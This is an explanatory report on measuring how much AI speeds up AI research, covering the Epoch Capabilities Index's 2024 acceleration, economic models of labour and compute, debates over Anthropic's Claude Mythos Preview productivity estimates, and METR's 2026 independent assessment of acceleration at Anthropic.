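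Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics for tracking the share of AI research that AI does and the consequences. Several overlap with these requests. The headcount metric excludes product, sales and legal staff. Another metric divides compute between pretraining, post-training, experiments, internal inference and serving customers. Chan and colleagues suggest comparing internal with external inference, because company growth alone would be expected to increase both.

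The metric closest to the index is capital's share of research spending:

capital share = compute costs for research ÷ total research spending

Chan and colleagues expect it to rise as AI takes over work from people, since companies then pay for chips instead of salaries. They rate it as highly feasible, because companies already separate these costs for budgets and taxes, and as less commercially sensitive than a full breakdown of compute. The spend-weighted index also uses it as the weight on compute.

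However, a rising capital share doesn't necessarily mean that AI is automating more of the research. The share also rises when a company pays for larger training runs, when chips become more expensive, or when researchers waste compute. Suppose a laboratory spends $2 billion on pay and $6 billion on compute, for a capital share of 75%. Of the $6 billion, it might spend $100 million on AI agents or $2 billion, with the rest going to experiments and training. The capital share is the same either way, but AI does far more of the research in the second case. Distinguishing the two cases requires a breakdown of compute spending, which Chan and colleagues rate as highly sensitive because competitors could learn from it. They recommend that governments collect both the capital share and the breakdown confidentially, perhaps publishing only industry totals.

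Headcount is also hard to interpret. Chan and colleagues expect automation to reduce the number of researchers eventually, but before then each researcher may become more valuable, so companies may hire more. A laboratory could therefore grow quickly whether AI contributes little or makes each new researcher more valuable. Companies would also collect most of these figures themselves and might understate automation if they feared regulation, so Chan and colleagues want independent organisations to check the figures.

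## The 2024 speed-up in AI capability scores

Laboratories keep most of these figures private, so outsiders look for AI's effect on research in the scores of released models. The scores should start to rise faster if AI is speeding up research, but they also started to rise faster in 2024, when AI could do very little research. A method that attributes the 2024 speed-up to AI can't be trusted to identify the cause of later ones.

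### How the index turns test results into one score

A single benchmark rarely lasts long enough to show a trend, because the best models soon answer nearly everything correctly. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by combining 41 of them, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It uses an equation from educational testing:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, or ECI score, and D and α are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three together from the test results alone, without using release dates or training compute, as its *Methodology* explains. Two models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared if other models were tested on both.

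A benchmark's slope determines how sharply it separates models. WeirdML, a test of writing machine-learning code, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, have the same estimated difficulty. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI.

The size of a point is arbitrary because Epoch AI sets the scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A rise of 15 points a year therefore means little until we compare it with the rise in another period. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, when the index launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time.

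In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues relate capability to training compute T:

C = k · ln T + b

Here k is the gain from one more log point of compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. If k stays fixed, b rises by k·g a year, where g is software progress, so

growth in C = k · (g_T + g)

On the paper's scale, where one unit equals about 24 ECI points, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year. Dividing by the average k of 0.168 gives 3.3 log points a year. The paper estimates that software progress contributes 1.8 of these, which leaves 1.5 for larger training runs. Scores can therefore speed up without AI having done any research, if training runs grow faster, software improves faster, or a new method changes k.

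### The change of pace in April 2024

Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in the capability scores of 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It kept the 17 models that set a new record and fitted two connected straight lines to their scores, trying 5,000 dates for the point where the lines meet. The lines fit best when they met on 8 April 2024. The record score rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year afterwards, or 1.85 times as fast.

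The 90% interval is 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio and March 2023 to August 2024 for the hinge. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI also compared them on two standard measures that penalise extra parameters. The hinged line did better on both, and still did better in about 90% of resamples on one measure and 80% on the other. Epoch AI did not compare the hinged line with a smooth curve, so the data might also fit a gradual acceleration.

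Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up, by 40% from October 2024. Ho and colleagues found a similar break in their own version of the index, but when they tested their method on simulated data with no acceleration, it still detected a break 38% of the time on average. A break found this way therefore needs support from other evidence.

### Testing the curves on later models

A stricter test is whether a curve fitted to early models' scores predicts the scores of later models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies this test to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML.

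Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, including a straight line, a hinged line, an exponential, and a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. Another of the eight used two unconnected lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and developers train them largely with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a computer can check.

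For the ECI, Epoch AI first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured how badly it predicted later ones. It then added the later models one at a time, refitting the curve and measuring the error each time. It judged the curves mainly by their average error over the following six months. Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, for example by filling in the days between releases, so that a burst of new models wouldn't look like faster progress.

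Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted those three best. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the test supports an acceleration more firmly than any exact rate. The test also can't correct for hindsight in the choice of curves, since few forecasters in June 2024 would have thought to draw a separate line for reasoning models, which nobody had released yet.

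WeirdML was the exception, and a single straight line fitted its scores best. Models taking that test get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

In September 2026, Epoch AI updated the ECI result with models released up to August. Reasoning models' scores had followed a straight line since September 2024.

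| Measure | Change of pace | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, hinged line | April 2024 | 8.3 points a year | 15.5 points a year | 1.85 |
| Ho and colleagues' scale, hinged line | April 2024 | 0.35 units a year | 0.69 units a year | 1.95 |
| METR time horizon, hinged line | October 2024 | – | – | 1.4 |
| ECI, separate lines | First reasoning models, September 2024 | 6.4 points a year | 14.2 points a year | 2.2 |

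Progress in the best public models had not accelerated a second time by August 2026, although AI was by then writing most of the code at some laboratories. AI may still have contributed to that progress, which might have slowed without its growing help.

### A new method and the compute behind it

Reasoning models are the most likely cause of the 2024 speed-up, but the dates don't quite match. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, five months after the best-fitting date for the start of the speed-up.

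The hinged line may account for some of this gap, because its two halves have to meet and so it can't show a sudden jump. On Epoch AI's separate lines, reasoning models started about 4.7 points above the others in September 2024, and their lead then grew by 7.8 points a year. Extended backwards, the two lines cross about seven months earlier, in February 2024. A jump in September could therefore produce a hinge in the spring even if nothing changed then.

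But the scores of non-reasoning models also began rising faster. The highest score was 126.2 in March 2023, set by GPT-4, and 126.5 in February 2024, set by Claude 3 Opus. A year later GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI also classes as a non-reasoning model, scored 137.6. The early scores are uncertain by several points, but a rise of 11 points in one year is probably too large to be explained by that uncertainty alone. Epoch AI warns that the reasoning and non-reasoning groups are not cleanly separate, because developers increased reinforcement learning and the compute used to answer questions at around the same time. It also counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so the comparison is partly between older and newer models. The data fit a broad change in training better than a single invention.

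Moving compute into reinforcement learning can raise scores quickly for a while. If a laboratory increases reinforcement learning compute from 1% to 100% of pretraining compute, it grows a hundredfold while the total for the training run only about doubles. After that, reinforcement learning compute can grow only about as fast as the laboratory's total compute, unless pretraining shrinks. Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, suggests that the acceleration may be temporary for this reason. Epoch AI's estimates are consistent with the early period of rapid growth. They put reinforcement learning at about 10% of pretraining compute for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and at between 10% and 100% for xAI's Grok 4, released that July.

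This shift can also inflate estimates of software progress. If analysts count only pretraining compute, they will attribute all the gains from extra reinforcement learning to better software, including those that came from using more compute.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, proposed an equation for how one method can take over from another:

time horizon = γ₁ · B · (1 + γ₂ · R)

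B is the capability of the base model, R is the contribution of reasoning, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. B and R each follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off. If R starts rising quickly as B levels off, their product can keep growing at a pace that looks exponential. On this account, steady growth depends on a supply of new methods, whoever invents them.

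Ge and colleagues' forecast has held up less well. They also fitted a single S-curve to 15 models and found that it had passed its midpoint in June 2025, which would mean that progress was already slowing. Such a curve levels off at twice its midpoint height. The best models had time horizons of around 100 minutes in mid-2025, so the ceiling would be roughly 200 minutes. METR measured a horizon of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released five days after the last model in the study's data. That measurement has a wide margin of error, but the ECI also kept rising in a straight line until June 2026, and METR was still reporting rapid improvement in November.

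### Benchmarks that suit the new models

Part of the speed-up could come from the mix of benchmarks. The ECI equation assumes that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, apart from differences in difficulty and slope. If new benchmarks concentrate on mathematics, coding and long chains of reasoning, the index gives more weight to the skills that reinforcement learning improves most. ECI scores could then rise faster without a similar speed-up in other abilities.

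Ho and colleagues also tested whether laboratories train their models to do well on particular benchmarks. They compared nine benchmarks on which laboratories had reported results with ten on which they hadn't. Models scored only 0.12 units higher on the first group, equal to about two months of progress at the faster pace, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is some evidence against such training, but the comparison can't detect a shift towards reasoning that affects both groups.

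The other measures that sped up don't show whether the speed-up was general, since METR's tasks are mostly software problems and the mathematics index shares several benchmarks with the ECI. Epoch AI also publishes separate scores for mathematics and software, but its *Domain-specific ECI* cautions against using them to compare long-term trends, because the method scales them all to rise at the same overall pace as the main index. The evidence for a speed-up is therefore strong for tasks with checkable answers but weak for other tasks. AI research includes both kinds, so a faster-rising ECI may overstate how quickly models are improving at research.

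### How much AI could have helped

AI assistance is the weakest explanation for the 2024 speed-up. METR measured time horizons of about six to nine minutes for the best models in early 2024, and 22 minutes for o1-preview that September. The research behind these models took place earlier, with weaker assistants. Popst doubts that AI made any laboratory researcher faster before Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-Codex, which came about 18 months after scores began rising faster. That opinion rests on anecdotes, but Cunningham and colleagues also found no clear evidence that AI was speeding up engineering as late as February 2025.

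The Jones model gives an estimate of how large AI's contribution would have had to be. Dividing Ho and colleagues' two rates by k gives 2.1 log points a year before the break and 4.1 after it. If training compute grew by 1.5 throughout, software progress rose from 0.6 to 2.6, more than quadrupling while the score's growth rate doubled. If r is 1 and human research effort grew by 1.15, as in the OpenAI example, the AI multiplier would have had to grow by 2.6 − 1.15 = 1.45 log points a year, or about 4.3x a year.

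That multiplier applies to all research effort. If AI helped only with labour, which had a weight of 0.33, each researcher would have had to get about 80 times as much done every year. Using a higher k of 0.20, from the Llama 2 models, reduces this to about 11 times. Both figures are implausibly high for 2024, given that Anthropic's staff reported a total gain of only fourfold in April 2026. The subtraction attributes to AI a speed-up that probably came from a new training method, more compute for reinforcement learning and a change in the benchmarks.

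The Jones model treats ideas as a steady flow that depends on effort, but one unusually good idea can double the pace of progress for two years. The residual will look the same whether people or AI found that idea, so analysts need direct evidence of what AI did, such as experiments that measure its effect on researchers' work or records of which advances it contributed.

### Choosing the baseline

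The 2024 speed-up also affects how large any later acceleration looks. If a laboratory's models began to improve by 28 ECI points a year, that would be 3.4 times the pace before April 2024 but only 1.8 times the pace after it.

Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress would be 16.6 points a year measured against the slower period and 31 measured against the faster one. The best public models nearly reached 16.6 points a year after April 2024, and that speed-up began when AI could have contributed little to it. METR faced the same choice of baseline when it assessed Anthropic in 2026 using the AECI, the company's internal version of the index.

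Anthropic's rule sets the baseline at the fastest sustained stretch before AI contributed much, which suggests using the faster period. But coding agents may already have contributed in the later months of that period, and ending the baseline earlier leaves very few models to measure. The highest score among reasoning models rose at about 23 points a year between o1-mini in September 2024 and o1 that December, then at about 13 points a year between o1 and o3 in April 2025.

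## Claude Mythos Preview: from faster staff to faster progress

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected partners because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It scored well above the trend of the company's earlier models on the AECI. Anthropic's technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI.

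In the model's system card, which reports the developer's tests of the model, Anthropic put AI's effect on its overall pace of progress at less than 2x, even though a bend in the scores and a fourfold gain in output look like AI speeding up AI research. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, quotes the company as calling the acceleration "well short of" a sustained doubling. The dispute that followed was about how productive the staff were and what had raised the scores.

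### From 4x labour to overall progress

A 4x gain for staff and an overall acceleration below 2x can both be correct, because staff are only one input. Researchers also need large numbers of chips to test ideas, and Mythos did not add any. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress through staff productivity alone would take a gain of roughly 40x, about ten times what it observed, but it did not publish the calculation.

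Ryan Greenblatt published a different one in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. It uses the Cobb-Douglas form, with weights that Greenblatt calls uncertain:

speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 · research compute^0.45

If research compute stays fixed and labour becomes four times as productive, the speed changes by a factor of

4^0.55 = 2.14

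Software is only part of AI progress, and more productive staff do not make training compute grow faster. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of progress to software and one-third to larger training runs, so overall progress speeds up by

(2/3 × 2.14) + (1/3 × 1) = 1.76

which Greenblatt rounds to 1.75x. For overall progress to double, software would have to improve 2.5 times as fast, and 2.5^(1/0.55) is 5.3. With these weights, then, staff would need to be about 5 times as productive, far less than Anthropic's 40 times.

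The result depends heavily on the exponent for labour. Greenblatt also finds 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and the earlier calculation from OpenAI's budget gave 0.33. The table shows the result for each value, holding software's share of progress at two-thirds.

| Exponent on labour | Software progress with 4x labour | Overall progress with 4x labour | Labour uplift needed for 2x overall |
|---|---|---|---|
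| 0.70 | 2.6x | 2.1x | 3.7x |
| 0.55 | 2.1x | 1.8x | 5.3x |
| 0.33 | 1.6x | 1.4x | 16x |
| 0.30 | 1.5x | 1.3x | 21x |
| 0.25 | 1.4x | 1.3x | 39x |

With an exponent of 0.7, a true 4x gain would already have put Anthropic over its threshold. The company's 40x figure fits an exponent of about 0.25, which is below Greenblatt's range but not far below the weight from OpenAI's budget. The share of progress that comes from software matters less than the exponent. That share is about 55% according to Ho and colleagues' figures, which lowers the result at Greenblatt's preferred exponent from 1.76x to 1.6x.

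All of these speeds apply at the moment of the gain, and the speedup from a single gain fades. Under the same assumptions as the earlier example of a coding model that doubles research effort overnight, software progress at 2.14 times its old pace slows to 1.24 times after a year, and overall progress is then only 1.16 times as fast as before. Reaching 5.3x once would therefore not meet Anthropic's threshold, which concerns a lasting change. Anthropic mentions diminishing returns to research effort in the system card, and its 40x may allow for them.

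### Faster staff or more staff

Greenblatt's formula requires the kind of uplift the post calls serial labour acceleration. Suppose Anthropic could give up all its AI tools and in exchange have every employee do everything faster, including thinking and meetings. The serial labour acceleration is the speed-up factor at which the company would be indifferent between making this trade and keeping the tools.

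A company could also ask how many times more employees of the same quality it would need to match the value of its AI tools without using AI. Greenblatt considers a given factor of extra staff much less useful than the same factor of extra speed. One reason is crowding, which λ measures in the Jones model. With λ at 0.75, the value used earlier for technology in general, having four times as many people is worth the same as having the original staff work 4^0.75, or 2.8, times as fast. Overall progress would then speed up by 1.5x instead of 1.76x.

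People asked about productivity can also easily answer about speed instead. An engineer might use AI to build in ten minutes a data dashboard that would have taken a day by hand. The engineer could truthfully report saving most of a day, even though nobody would have built the dashboard without AI.

Greenblatt thinks a 4x serial acceleration at Anthropic is very unlikely, and gives a low-confidence estimate of 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone. With the exponent at 0.55, speeding up staff by 1.55x makes software progress 1.27 times as fast and overall progress 1.18 times as fast. If the acceleration had really been 4x, Greenblatt's median date for an "Automated Coder", a milestone in forecasts of automated research, would have moved from four years away to about 1.3 years away.

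### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic soon published a figure based on merged code rather than on staff estimates of their own productivity. *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, the company's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day into its codebase as in 2024. Anthropic warned that this was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the number of lines and not their quality. In July, Kwa tried to estimate how large the true gain could be.

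Kwa treats a researcher's output as a combination of code and everything else, such as planning experiments and discussing results:

output = code^β · other work^(1−β)

β is the share of working time that went on coding before AI. Kwa sets it at 0.5 and assumes that AI gives no help with the other half. An eightfold rise in code then raises output by

8^0.5 = 2.83

The 0.5 is roughly the median of the values people told Kwa they found reasonable. The gain would be 2x if researchers spent a third of their time coding and 4.3x if they spent 70%, so a time-use survey from before 2025 would help more than further modelling.

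The formula also assumes that code can replace other work fairly easily, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. Kwa varied the elasticity and found that the answer hardly changed. With an elasticity of 0.5, extra code is of little use without more of the other work, so researchers would move time away from coding. To produce eight times as much code, they would have to write it 23 times as fast in 17% of their time. With the time this frees for other work, their gain would still be 2.75x. With an elasticity of 2, they would spend 83% of their time coding at only 4.8 times the old speed, and the gain would be 2.91x.

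This stability is partly luck. When the elasticity is near 1, the effect of changing it is proportional to (ln M)²/2 − ln M, where M is the growth in code. That expression is zero when M is e², or about 7.4, which is close to the eightfold rise in code. With a much larger or smaller rise, the answer would depend more on the elasticity.

Kwa also considered a version in which AI speeds up routine code much more than important code. The gain falls to between 2.3x and 2.7x, and Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5x.

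#### Longer code and less useful code

AI-written code may be longer than human code that does the same thing. For ten developers in an earlier METR trial, the code for a finished task was between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long when they could use AI. Dividing the 8-fold rise in code by a middle value of 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold rise. Kwa's version with routine and important code then gives a gain of 1.8x to 2.1x.

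Kwa replies that verbosity can't explain the recent growth. Code per person was already 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, when AI probably wrote most of it. Over the next two quarters it rose to 5.8 and then 8 times the old level, and Kwa has not noticed the newer models being much wordier. This is a good argument that the rise isn't all padding, but the initial 2.5-fold rise could still include a good deal of it.

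More of the code may also be of little use. Before Mythos, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* argued that easily produced, low-value code raises AI's share of code while adding little to output. Anthropic's own examples include work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes to reduce a type of error, which the supervising engineer estimated would have taken a person four years. The fixes may have been worth far less than four years of someone's time.

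Kwa responds that people have more valuable ways to spend their time. If AI speeds up work on a minor tool by less than 25 times and a researcher still chooses to build it, each hour the tool would have taken by hand must be worth at least 4% of an hour of ordinary hand coding. But that minimum is low enough that much of the new code could be worth almost nothing.

The two problems also compound each other. Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's at METR, suggested that AI might make code 1.5 times as long and that about half the code might have very little value. On those assumptions, the eightfold rise shrinks to about 2.7-fold, and if half of working time goes to coding, the gain is only 1.6x.

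#### Bottlenecks in other work

Extra code should add little if research can't advance without more work other than coding. Kwa argues that the code figures rule out the extreme case, where every unit of code needs a fixed amount of other work. In that case, if coding used to take half of researchers' time and now took none, their output could only double, because they could at most double the time they spend on other work. They would have no reason to write eight times as much code.

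That argument depends on researchers dividing their time sensibly, and Kwa acknowledges that they may not. Writing code with AI can be fun, and company policy may encourage it. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck and that staff now produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. If engineers write extra code because it takes almost no effort, the amount of code could grow eightfold while something else limits research. The count also includes anyone at Anthropic who merges code, whether or not they do research.

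Using Greenblatt's exponent, Kwa converts the 2.83x gain into a 1.77x speedup in software progress and calculates that doubling the pace of software progress would require staff to be 3.5 times as productive. Greenblatt's requirement of 5.3x is higher because it is for doubling the pace of overall progress, including the third that comes from larger training runs. The next table applies both steps to all the estimates, with an exponent of 0.55.

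| Estimate | Labour uplift | Software progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff | 4x | 2.1x | 1.8x |
| Kwa, simple formula | 2.83x | 1.8x | 1.5x |
| Kwa, central estimate | 2.5x | 1.7x | 1.4x |
| Rush's example | 1.6x | 1.3x | 1.2x |
| Greenblatt | 1.55x | 1.3x | 1.2x |

Anthropic's conclusion that the speedup was below 2x therefore holds for every estimate here, including its own staff's. But Anthropic's margin of safety looks much too large if Greenblatt's weights are right. None of these figures includes growth in research compute, which also speeds up progress but does not count as AI's contribution.

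### How reliable are the staff's estimates?

Developers have badly misjudged AI's effect on their speed before. In the first half of 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on their own projects and could use AI on some tasks but not others. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%. The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

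The developers in the trial thought tasks took about 0.8 times as long with AI, but they actually took 1.19 times as long, so the developers overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing Anthropic's 4x by the same factor gives 2.7x. However, there is no particular reason to expect the error to be the same size, and the developers in the trial had much weaker tools and less practice with them.

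Starting in August 2025, METR tried to update the trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI. Of those who did take part, between 30% and 50% held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty by hand. As AI becomes more useful, trials like this lose more of the developers and tasks that AI helps most.

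The update covers open-source developers using tools from before Mythos, so it doesn't test the 4x figure. But it leaves the field relying on surveys just when the effect has probably become large.

The wording of survey questions can affect the answers as much as the AI model does. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much they gained from AI. The median answer was 3x for the speed of their work but 1.4x to 2x for its value, depending on how METR phrased the question. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains. Seven people answered at least 10x to two or more of the questions about value. METR could check the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

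Anthropic's poll asked staff about output on the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway, which should already exclude some low-value work. If it had asked about speed instead, scaling the 4x by METR's ratio would put the gain in value at 1.9x to 2.7x, close to Kwa's range.

The 4x figure came from a March 2026 poll on Anthropic's internal chat, which 130 research staff chose to answer. Staff who use AI the most may have been the most likely to answer. They picked from a list of options, and the question included an example of a 1.25x gain, which may have lowered some answers. Anthropic expects the true gain was "somewhat lower" than 4x but finds the overall claim plausible.

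METR had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey. In May 2026, METR reviewed the company's February risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and found that the survey of how staff used the model provided little evidence about risk. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed that the risk that the model would cause a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but for other reasons, including its own tests.

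The March poll was much larger, but it kept the coarse options. METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and asking managers, who can compare what several people produce. Greenblatt would rather hear from employees who understand the different meanings of uplift, even if they are not a representative sample. Neither approach had replaced the self-reports by the autumn, when Anthropic's staff were reporting a gain of about 12x.

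Anthropic judged that Mythos was below the threshold mainly because, in daily use, the model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. It did not rely on the poll for this judgment. In the first weeks, some staff claimed that Mythos had made major research contributions by itself. When the company followed up, each contribution was real but smaller than first described, or different, and in some cases the model had carried out a plan that a person had specified.

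### What raised the scores

Staff estimates concern what Mythos could do for later research, whereas the jump in its own scores came from work by people and earlier models. To measure the jump, Anthropic fitted trend lines to those of its models that had set a new high on the AECI, with the slope changing at one of the three models before Mythos. If the slope changes at Claude Opus 4.5, the pace rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it changes at Opus 4.6, the pace rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.3.

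The steeper slope depends mostly on two models that came out two months apart. If Mythos had come out a month later with the same score, the slope would have been about 45 points a year. Mythos was also too strong for most of the benchmarks, which makes its score less certain. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes the jump as about six months of progress in two, but also reports an outside estimate that Mythos was in line with the trend on Epoch AI's public index. That estimate converts Anthropic's own scores to the public scale, so it isn't an independent test of the model.

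AI assistance is unlikely to have caused a bend this large. Under Greenblatt's formula, staff would have had to be about 4.5 times as productive while building Mythos to make progress 1.86 times as fast, and 26 times as productive to make it 4.3 times as fast. For most of that work, their best model was Opus 4.6 or something weaker. In February, staff estimated their productivity gain from Opus 4.6 at a median of 2x and a mean of 2.5x. Even a 2.5x gain would make overall progress only 1.4 times as fast, and Todd doubts the gain was that large.

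Anthropic also argues that, given the timing, if AI caused the bend, earlier models must be responsible and not Mythos. Greenblatt objects that this isn't reassuring, because we should then expect a better model to cause an even larger acceleration. The objection is fair, but it doesn't affect the calculation above, which shows that the earlier models probably weren't helpful enough to cause the bend.

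Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to human research. It interviewed the people involved, who confirmed that they had made the advances without much help from AI. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence and also the evidence it is least able to share, though it gave outside reviewers more detail. Interviews about particular advances could miss small gains across many experiments. If AI made every experiment a little quicker to set up, for example, no single advance would depend on it.

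#### A larger training run

Todd suggests that Anthropic may simply have trained an unusually large model. Mythos costs about five times as much to use as the company's previous models, which could mean it is about five times as large. A jump in training compute produces capabilities earlier, but a company can't keep making jumps of that size.

In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic put Mythos 5.8 points above the earlier AECI trend. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a log point of training compute adds about 6.5 points on the public index. If the AECI behaves the same way, a training run with only about 2.4 times the trend level of compute would account for the whole excess (5.8/6.5 = 0.89 log points).

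A model five times as large could easily have used that much extra compute, since its training compute would be 25 times as large under the Chinchilla rule. But the price is weak evidence of size, because a company with too few chips to serve everyone can charge more for its best model.

Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos, provides better evidence. It scored only 1.0 point above the old trend, within the margin of error. Zvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, reads this as a sign that Mythos was above trend because of its size. If Anthropic's researchers had found methods that greatly improved models of any size, Opus 4.7 should have benefited too.

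The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic may have started training Opus 4.7 before some of the new methods were ready. Some methods also work much better in large runs, as the transformer did, so better research and a larger run could have produced the jump together. And Opus 4.7 came too soon to show whether Mythos was speeding up research.

Some evidence points against an unusual increase in compute. Greenblatt has guessed from Anthropic's total supply of chips that Mythos took about 10^27 operations to train, roughly in line with the long-run trend for the largest models. The increase in compute could still have been unusually large for Anthropic if its earlier models were below that trend. Todd notes that the company had been behind on Epoch AI's index and may have been catching up.

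Todd also considers that models may be learning general skills of planning and correcting their own mistakes, which would make scores on long tasks rise faster and faster. Todd finds a larger training run, or a fluke combined with catching up, more plausible, though one model is too little data to rule out the other explanations.

The scores of later models should help separate these explanations. A single large run raises scores once, after which they improve at the old pace, while growing help from AI could keep the pace high.

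## METR's 2026 assessment of acceleration at Anthropic

By autumn 2026, Anthropic had several models newer than Mythos Preview, including some it had not released, and it let METR examine their scores. METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before and that AI was responsible for most of the increase. METR described its access to the company's data as unprecedented, but Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from the published version.

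### Eleven weeks of access

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. A passage from the assessment quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also lists measures of pretraining and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.)

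*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. It relied on Anthropic's records and on interviews with the people who could explain them. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and midway through the assessment it dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety.

METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had discussed a job at Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies by criticising the redactions.

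Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, other intermediate measures, and details of possible bottlenecks. Without those estimates, outsiders lack Anthropic's own value of g, the starting point for separating AI's contribution from that of investment.

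Publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled the matter. METR writes that much of it could plausibly be read in several ways, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to interpret it.

### How much faster the scores rose

METR's main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

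*dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post that redraws METR's chart, puts the newer trend at about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before that. Anthropic had found almost the same slopes in April, when it placed the change in slope at Claude Opus 4.5, but its estimate relied on very few models. Mythos had exceeded the old trend by 5.8 points, and by October 2026 the faster trend was about 14 points above where the old one would have been. If Mythos had been a single jump from an unusually large training run, scores should have returned to the old pace afterward, and the gap should not have kept growing.

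This evidence depends partly on the unreleased models, which METR dated from the day most Anthropic employees could use them. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could still fit a jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate. Adding the unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7x, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9x. dprkay suspects that two of them are versions of models Anthropic did release, so they may add less independent evidence than the same number of distinct models would.

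A jump and a faster trend could also both be real. dprkay finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits the chart well, and delaying the change by ten weeks gives 1.69. These are exploratory lines drawn on a published chart, with no formal test of which fits best, but they show how much of the estimate depends on treating Mythos as part of a steady trend.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
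|---|---|
| METR's main AECI analysis | 1.9x (1.5x–2.8x) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1x–2.9x |
| METR, including all developers' models | 1.4x |
| dprkay, with a separate jump at Mythos | 1.6x–1.7x |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2x; 1.3x or 3x would not be surprising |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the method of turning test results into points. Brinsa reports that changing the assumed distribution of task difficulty produces the range from 1.1x to 2.9x, and that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

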